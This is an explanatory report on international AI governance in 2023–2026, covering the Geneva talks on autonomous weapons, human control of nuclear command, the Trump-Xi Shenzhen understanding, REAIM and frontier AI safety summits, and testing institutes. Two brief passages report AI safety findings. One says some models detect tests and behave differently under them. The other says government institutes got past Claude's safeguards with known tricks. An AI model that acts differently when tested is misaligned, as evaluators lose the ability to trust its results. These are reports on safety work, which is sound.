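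The list of opponents changed more than the vote total. In the 2023 committee vote, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution. In 2026 the opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Israel and North Korea had abstained in 2023, while the United States had neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. India no longer voted against it. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in both years.

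The vote totals are good evidence that most states want talks on new rules, but weaker evidence of how many would ratify a strict treaty. Voting for negotiations does not commit a government to accept whatever the negotiators produce.

### Five days in November

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni. Governments had already proposed two incompatible plans. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating an agreement to limit or prevent killing by machines without human control. The seven countries wanted to finish a binding protocol within a year. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding document.

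Three campaign organisations supported a one-year mandate in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), arguing that after a decade of discussion the elements of a treaty were already known. Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch adviser who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that negotiators could finish in 15 months, according to Antena 3. The estimate is reasonable for governments that agree on the aim, but it is little guide to how long it would take to persuade a government that opposes any new law.

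The urgency of the matter depends partly on what armies already use, and accounts differ. Stop Killer Robots says that forces have tested or deployed autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites a report by the German news agency DPA that experts see no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use. Some of this disagreement is about the word "fully". A missile-defence gun that can fire on its own meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but few people mean such a gun when they talk about killer robots. It is also hard to tell from a video of a drone strike whether a person approved the target.

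The conference stalled on its first morning. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, and without consensus the delegates could not adopt an agenda. Thöni stopped the meeting before noon and sent the delegations into informal consultations. Six hours later he was still trying to resolve the dispute, and Russia's representative assured him of Russia's full support.

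DPA reported in IBTimes UK that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end, and that no other state backed the demand. Russia's representative complained of "politically motivated statements" by the European Union. Excélsior had reported before the conference that Russia was trying to prevent the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. That may have been Russia's only motive, but the objection also used up time in a five-day meeting.

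The delegates spent much of the week in closed informal sessions. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that on Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president because the closed negotiations excluded several states outside the convention, Antena 3 reported. Egypt signed the CCW but has never ratified it.

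The talks ran past their deadline on Friday evening. Technicians needed the main hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship match, so the delegates crowded into a smaller room upstairs. Before midnight many of them huddled around Russia's representative, and later fifteen delegates conferred in whispers on a staircase. These details come from an Agence France-Presse report reproduced in Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

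The agency had also seen a draft under which states would negotiate a "framework protocol". The protocol would mainly have set out the humanitarian law that already applies to autonomous weapons and explored ways to carry it out, with further rules "where appropriate". The draft conceded a lot to governments that consider existing law sufficient, but it would still have started negotiations on a protocol, and the conference did not adopt it.

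Negotiators reached agreement after four in the morning on Saturday. Diplomats told Reuters that the negotiators had spent hours on a handful of words (*Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). One was "negotiate". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word, so the conference settled on a milder verb.

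### What the new mandate allows

The decision of 21 November gives the group of experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus. Anews reported that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. A government might accept a strict paragraph in a declaration but reject it in a protocol, so delegates will find it hard to judge any compromise until they know which they are writing.

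Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The Red Cross said it regretted a missed opportunity.

The earlier mandates help in judging between these views. The parties asked for a discussion of questions in 2013, possible measures in 2021, elements of an instrument in 2023, and the instrument itself in 2026. Each mandate went further than the one before, which Tegmark's description leaves out. But the phrase "elaborate, by consensus" was also in the 2021 mandate, and the experts' report the following year contained no rules. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, since the UN committee that wrote the 2024 convention on cybercrime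 had a mandate to "elaborate" one. In that case, however, the General Assembly had said from the start that the result would be a convention.

Thöni expected the experts to clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they could regulate instead. That is close to the two-tier approach, so the structure most supporters want has probably survived. The conference did not get to its other business. Nakamitsu was disappointed that procedural disputes had prevented the parties from reviewing how they were carrying out the convention's existing rules, at a time when conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing.

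She wanted the work on autonomous weapons to begin the following Monday, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The experts start with an agreed set of elements, which they did not have in 2023, but they still need the consent of every government that weakened those elements in September.

### Who opposed what

About 100 states soon supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters. The three opponents' reasons differ. Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian foreign ministry repeated his country's view that existing law is enough. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that Russia also fears a treaty aimed at killer robots would cover highly automated systems that armies already have. Russia therefore wants states to agree on the subject and limits of any rules before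 setting a date to sign them. He cited the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty as a warning, because he thinks states adopted it in a hurry and it changed little in practice.

After years of work on a definition, the experts adopted a characterisation by consensus in September, with Russia present. This weakens the argument for settling the definition first, though that argument has some merit. It would be stronger if Russia had said which existing systems the September wording wrongly covers.

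The United States continued to prefer national guidelines. According to Kozyulin, Israel stresses that whether an attack is lawful depends on the conditions of use and the role people play in it, not on autonomy alone. Few supporters of a treaty would dispute this for weapons aimed at military equipment, but they disagree when the target is a person.

The United States and Russia also behaved differently in Geneva. According to Antena 3, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for a statement that everyone could accept. One diplomat told Agence France-Presse that a single delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, suggested that other countries were behind Russia. "Nobody's innocent," he said. It is hard to find out who is right under a consensus rule, because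 once one government has objected, others that dislike a proposal have no need to object in public.

Several American allies were also sceptical. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3's account of a Guardian report. Kommersant lists the same four as doubtful about binding limits. The Guardian's list also includes France and Germany, but WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, puts those two among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

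The likely explanation for France is that it was seeking support for a hybrid agreement with some binding provisions and some non-binding measures, according to Head Topics, so a reporter could have placed it on either side. In October it had also joined 50 countries in calling human control over the use of force urgent, which does not commit it to a particular legal form. Germany's position is less clear, and neither country can safely be counted as a firm opponent of a protocol.

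China, Iran and Ukraine expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, though China and Iran had abstained three weeks earlier on the resolution calling for negotiations. According to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, China favours a binding instrument "when the conditions have matured". She calls this position a carefully cultivated ambiguity. It lets China side with the majority in Geneva without committing to a date or to the text of a prohibition.

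### Should supporters leave the CCW?

Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one without Russia's consent, either through the General Assembly or in a separate conference of willing states. Human Rights Watch (2022) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic recommended such a process after the talks failed in 2021. All participants would aim to make new law, and they would decide by majority vote.

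The CCW's record is a large part of the case for leaving it. Its parties have not adopted a new restriction on a weapon for 30 years, according to the Guardian. The protocol they added in 2003 deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Supporters of a ban on landmines, and later of one on cluster munitions, negotiated outside the CCW. November's conference added to the case for leaving because one delegation used the rules of procedure to take up much of the week, and the conference is held only every five years.

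More than 60 UN members do not belong to the CCW but could take part fully in a process run by the General Assembly. Such a process could also cover police use of autonomous weapons, their spread to armed groups and the ethics of letting machines kill, subjects that Human Rights Watch says the CCW talks in Geneva have neglected. Stop Killer Robots adds that no state can block discussion in the General Assembly by abusing consensus.

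The usual reply is that the main military powers would stay out. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against starting negotiations, so they would be unlikely to join a treaty others wrote over their objections. The treaty would bind mostly states that do not lead in developing these weapons. A government that expected to fight a country outside the treaty might hesitate to give up weapons its enemy would keep. The negotiators would also have less help from the armed forces that know most about how the systems work, and might write definitions that fit the systems badly.

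This is a strong objection, but it also applies to the CCW. Russia or the United States could join a consensus on a protocol in 2028 and never ratify it. The forums differ more clearly in what the text would contain, because in the CCW governments that may never accept the rules can still weaken them for everyone else. Supporters of consensus can answer that a weak text that the military powers have agreed to may influence how they train and equip their forces, even if they never ratify it.

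A treaty can also influence states that don't join it. According to WGCU, the United States never ratified the landmine ban but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. Such influence would be harder to achieve with autonomous weapons, because armies are investing heavily in them and expect them to become more useful.

The new mandate makes states less likely to leave the CCW early. Governments that are undecided, or that want the military powers included, can now argue that the Geneva talks should have their two years. Campaigners had already returned to the CCW before the conference, asking for a protocol there instead of a separate process. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should still be ready to consider another route. States could prepare one without abandoning Geneva. In 2025 governments held consultations in New York while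 the experts continued their work under the CCW, and the General Assembly could arrange more before 2028 by a simple majority.

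## What has been agreed on nuclear command and other military uses of AI?

The Geneva talks deal only with autonomous weapons. Armed forces also use AI to interpret satellite images, plan operations and recommend targets, and they could use it in the systems that control nuclear weapons. No treaty deals specifically with these uses. Governments have addressed them in summit statements, declarations and General Assembly resolutions.

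### Where AI could enter a nuclear decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, links and procedures through which a leader learns of an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders. In the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars track the missiles later in their flight. Officers compare the readings and judge whether the attack is real. They brief the president on a set of prepared options, and only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Before they launch, crews check the codes that authenticate the order. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast would take much less, so the president might have only a few minutes to decide.

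AI could help at almost every step before the launch order. Software could compare sensor readings faster than an officer can, predict where incoming missiles will land, or draft options for a response. If this gave a president ten minutes to decide instead of five, it would make a mistaken launch less likely.

But a government may use the time it saves to act sooner. Deen (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making*, lists decisions made at "machine speed" among the main dangers. *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, from the UN's information office for Western Europe (UNRIC), warns that people may be less able to intervene before a crisis escalates. A government that expects its rival's software to react in seconds also has a reason to shorten its own procedures.

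False alarms are the best-documented risk. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov relied on a general idea of how wars start, which a program trained only on sensor readings would have lacked. Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they would have to train such a program on simulations.

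Even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Suppose also that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. Over 100,000 days, the system would give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any single alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. An officer who knew only that the system was right on 99.9 per cent of days might trust it far too much.

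### What human control does and does not exclude

A rule that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons clearly excludes a computer that launches them on its own. The Soviet Union came close to building one in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. According to most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

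The same rule permits AI in all the earlier steps. One program might report an attack and another might rank the possible responses before a president chooses among them. The president would still make the decision, but if both programs were wrong, human control would offer little protection.

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France adopted a stricter rule that also covers the work leading up to a decision on nuclear use. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. Those actions presumably include assessing a warning, but the three countries did not specify how much a person must check or how long the check should take.

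Neither rule covers conventional operations that could lead to nuclear war. Some radars and satellites support both conventional and nuclear forces. If a decision-support system recommended a strike on such a radar without recognising its nuclear role, the other side might take the strike as preparation for a nuclear attack.

### The statement in Lima and the vote in New York

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear point in their published accounts of the meeting. *中美AI “拐点”？* ("A Turning Point for US and Chinese AI?"), published by China's state broadcaster CCTV News in October 2026, repeated both points, which suggests that Beijing still accepts them.

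The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not warning or analysis. Both governments probably gave up little by making it, since neither is known to have planned automatic launches. It is still firmer than anything the two countries have since published on military AI, because they made the same commitment in nearly the same words.

A year later, Mexico and other states proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, again with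 44 abstentions.

In the resolution, the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" of these systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, the nine states that voted against it were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says that all the nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the opponents, so it must have abstained.

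Three of the opponents had already promised human control in 2022, in terms at least as detailed as the Assembly's demand, so they probably did not object to human control itself. They may have wanted to stop states without nuclear weapons from setting conditions for nuclear command systems, or feared that "oversight" would restrict software they already use. The resolution also opens by reaffirming that only the elimination of nuclear weapons offers an absolute guarantee against their use. That wording alone is unlikely to explain the votes, because the five original nuclear powers accepted similar wording at the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

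*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious step still limited by rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. RSIS is more hopeful because the resolution gives governments a place to keep discussing the human role in nuclear command. Both assessments are reasonable, but the discussion will achieve little unless nuclear-armed states take part.

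In early December 2026, 75 states urged nuclear-armed governments to keep their nuclear weapons entirely under human control. They did so at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. The 75 states also warned of the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

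Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The American account of what they agreed on military AI comes mainly from a CNBC interview the next day, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI in general. Bessent added that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

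The Chinese account differs. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention military decisions. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi had already used the phrase in Washington two months earlier. The phrase therefore seems to express China's general position on AI and can't be taken as confirmation of what Bessent said.

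No joint text has appeared. The military agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that China had published its account of the talks but Washington had not yet done so. By contrast, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), two days after Xi's state dinner in September. At the September summit, the two governments had also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

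Trump's remarks were less specific than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimal limits on AI would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* ("Trump: I Discussed AI with President Xi, and Both Agreed Some Limits Are Good"). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference. Frudd (2026), writing for The Epoch Times, asked the White House for further comment on the agreement but had received no answer by publication.

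Bessent's account is useful evidence because NDTV reported that he was beside Trump at the start of the meeting. The leaders very likely did discuss military AI. But his account is one side's description of an oral understanding, and China could later say that it agreed only to the general principle in Xinhua's report.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three issued a "peace declaration". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* lists oil supplies, UN reform and criticism of the International Criminal Court among the declaration's other subjects, but not AI.

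A dialogue on nuclear risks would be a natural place to discuss AI in nuclear command. Negotiators can't currently attach a rule to a treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, because the last one, New START, expired in February 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, The Straits Times, 2026).

### What "major" leaves open

Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's two statements also differ on which decisions require a human. If humans must take part in "any" military decision, a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile breaks the rule. Both navies have such guns, so he probably didn't mean "any" literally. If the rule covers only "major" actions, the guns are allowed, but someone has to decide what counts as major.

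Governments could measure an action by the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the target or the likely political consequences. An action often ranks low on one measure and high on another. Sinking a warship with one drone is a small operation if governments count weapons, but it could start a war. A cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity may involve no weapon in the ordinary sense.

Bessent also said that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". A president who approves an air campaign meets this condition, even if software then picks the targets for a month. "Involved" is also a low standard, because it applies to a technician who loads the munitions as well as to a commander who weighs each target.

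Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that clear limits on which decisions people must make would guard against the rubber-stamping that the ICRC fears. He said the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before its enemies. He also thought there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

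A case from 2026 partly provides such a scenario. CCTV News, citing CNN, describes a US patrol on the high seas that prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer reviewed the report more closely and discovered that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot had misidentified the cargo. If the ship had belonged to a rival power, boarding it could have caused a serious crisis, although few people would call the boarding a major military operation.

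People were involved throughout, so the case would have satisfied Bessent's condition even if the boarding had gone ahead. The useful safeguard was the officer's second look at the evidence. A rule requiring analysts to label reports written with AI would have given officers a reason to recheck the evidence earlier.

The Shenzhen understanding also leaves both governments free to expand their use of military AI, and Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities, according to Frudd. American law could define the human role more precisely, but Congress has not passed the two bills Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to protect human accountability, judgement and skills as the military adopts AI.

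### The American declaration of 2023

The United States produced the most detailed set of measures, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it undertake to carry out ten measures. Senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, and operators should learn the systems' limits and guard against automation bias. Developers should give each system a well-defined purpose, document how they built it, and test it throughout its life. They should also make it possible to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

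Most of these measures are ordinary good practice for any dangerous machine, which made the declaration easy for armed forces to accept. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. It doesn't provide for inspections or require states to report, and each state decides for itself what "appropriate" testing or care means.

The original version of February 2023 also included a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, in much the same words that the United States, Britain and France had used in 2022. The United States removed that commitment when it revised the text in November, so the declaration gained broad support without any commitment on nuclear decisions.

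It is unclear whether the Trump administration supports the declaration. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. His administration has also voted against a UN resolution on military AI and did not join the latest summit declaration on the subject. The administration could keep following the declaration, since it is a voluntary list of good practices and not regulation, but is unlikely to promote it abroad.

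### The REAIM summits

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits called REAIM, for "responsible AI in the military domain". Companies, researchers and campaigners attend as well as governments. Each summit has ended with a non-binding text that governments may endorse.

| Summit | Text | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
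| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration with 20 principles | 35 | No | No |

The call to action in The Hague was mostly a general appeal for responsible use. The Seoul blueprint was more practical and covered issues such as risk assessment, human involvement and preventing terrorists from using AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction. At A Coruña, governments affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and supported clear chains of command, testing and training. They also encouraged one another to share information about national oversight where security allowed.

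Fewer than half of the about 85 governments that attended in A Coruña endorsed the resulting text. Britain, France and Germany were among those that did. The more specific commitments may have put some governments off, but China had already declined to endorse the Seoul text, and the United States had a new administration. The totals give a fair picture of support for each text, though they can change as governments add their names later.

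### The General Assembly and decision-support systems

The General Assembly, where every state has a vote, only began to consider military AI in 2024, according to the United Nations. Until then, governments had discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN. UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want* reports that the Netherlands and South Korea drafted the Assembly's first resolution on it. The same two countries hosted the first two REAIM summits.

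The consultation under that resolution, 79/239, focused on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, to avoid duplicating the work in Geneva. This section therefore covers decision-support systems, which the UN's disarmament office includes in its description of the subject, alongside systems that help secure borders and fight piracy.

The case for these decision-support tools is stronger than the case for AI in nuclear command. UNRIC cites a July report by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which finds that they can help commanders include proportionality in their planning and so reduce civilian harm. But they could also recommend more targets than anyone has time to check.

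The Assembly has not said how to distinguish the helpful use from the dangerous one. It has not set a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation, required anyone to keep a record of it, or required officers to know which parts of a report came from a machine. Such rules would be easier to write than a definition of "major", because armies already have such procedures for human intelligence reports.

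Support for the resolutions remains broad. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a new one on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee's resolution on nuclear command received 51 fewer votes in favour. The United States had supported the first resolution on military AI in 2024, but it joined Russia in voting against the new one.

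## What have governments agreed together about frontier AI safety?

No treaty on the safety of frontier AI is in force. Governments have issued declarations at four summits, and in 2024 Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to promise not to build a model whose risks they could not control. Governments have also set up a network of testing institutes, a UN scientific panel and a UN forum for debate. The Council of Europe has written a broader treaty on AI and human rights, but only one signatory has ratified it and it does not cover defence.

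### From catastrophe to development

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss frontier AI and the worst harm it might do. On the opening day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration with the EU (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). In the official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that companies developing unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The governments also promised to identify shared risks and to work together "as appropriate", but this wording is so vague that it would be hard to show that any of them had broken the promise.

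The next day, a smaller group that did not include China went further. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and the main Western AI companies as agreeing that governments should help test new models for risks to national security and society.

The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed a declaration at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024 (Australian Department of Industry, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards, for instance by helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). This was the most specific promise governments had made to one another about frontier AI. They meant to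 have proposals ready for the next summit, but it ended without common thresholds.

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and hosted it in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt mainly with access, jobs, energy use and the public interest. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

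India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its declaration has seven voluntary pillars, which the organisers called "Chakras", including training people, widening access and making AI trustworthy and energy-efficient (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*). It contains no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*. At first, 86 countries and two international organisations were reported to have endorsed it. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) listed endorsements from 89 countries and the EU.

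| Summit | Governments endorsing | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Shared risk thresholds, testing |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | Public interest, access, sustainability |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Spreading AI's benefits |

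The least demanding texts, from Bletchley Park and New Delhi, are the only ones that both the United States and China have signed. At Bletchley Park, the two countries agreed on what the danger was. But by New Delhi, the emphasis had moved from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Two reasons for the change are unrelated to whether the models had become safer. Most of the governments that joined later have no frontier developer at home, and they worry more about getting chips and skills than about what a foreign model might do. The US government's priorities also changed when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

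### The companies' promise in Seoul

The strictest text from any of the summits is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024. The commitments apply to companies and are politically but not legally binding. The 16 original signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, along with Samsung and Naver of South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. More had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Chinese developer DeepSeek never signed.

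The commitments on thresholds describe a procedure:

1. The company assesses the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. It takes advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, and checks how close each model is to a threshold.
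3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard is enough, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

According to the UK government, the companies were to publish all this in safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Most of the large developers did so. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* adds that they agreed to put enough staff and money into the work and to be open about how they did it. They may withhold details that would increase the risk or give away sensitive commercial information.

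"Develop" is the strongest word in the text, because a company that promised only not to release a dangerous model could still train it and use it internally, and the model could be stolen. But each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own model and judges whether its own safeguards are adequate. Two developers could both keep the promise even if one stopped at a model that helps a biology student make a known pathogen and the other stopped only at a model that helps experts design a new one. The shared thresholds that ministers discussed the next day would have prevented this difference.

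The G7 group of rich democracies has a similar voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023 with a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies report on their practices through a common questionnaire. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to the questionnaire in May 2026, but the G7 leaders didn't mention the process in the texts from their Évian summit a month later. At the summit, they met the heads of AI companies over lunch and adopted a declaration on protecting children online.

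### Shared science and joint tests

The Bletchley summit also commissioned a scientific review, now called the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, and its advisory panel had members from over 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The United States took part in the first edition but did not back the second.

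The report makes no policy recommendations. It finds that some models can detect tests and behave differently during them, so good test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. It also notes that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Governments can use such a report without signing an agreement. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants said that the report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law.

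The testing institutes are the most practical result of the summits. Britain and the United States founded the first two in 2023, and in November 2024 ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

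The members have run several joint tests. In the first, institutes gave the same tasks to one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in test setup changed the scores. Singapore then led a trial of two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, and people had to check the software that graded the answers. A third exercise, in 2025, looked at data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks involving agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Separately, the British and American institutes tested a version of Anthropic's Claude before its release in 2024 and got around its safeguards with known tricks.

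These results are useful to anyone who might later check compliance with an agreement, because two governments that test the same model differently could reach opposite conclusions in good faith. But the network cannot demand a model from a company or delay a release.

Access to unreleased models depends on arrangements within each country. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order in June 2026 invited developers to give the US government up to 30 days' access to models before release, but ruled out any compulsory licence. The order did not specify whether the government would use the 30 days for testing.

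### The treaty that leaves out defence

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding treaty on AI. It had negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan.

Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* mentions duties to stop AI from undermining democratic institutions and to tell users when AI has generated content. Parties must also assess risks throughout a system's life, give people a remedy when AI violates their rights, and consider whether to ban some uses. They report to a conference of the parties, which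 cannot punish them. The convention applies to frontier models as it does to any other AI system and sets no limit on capability.

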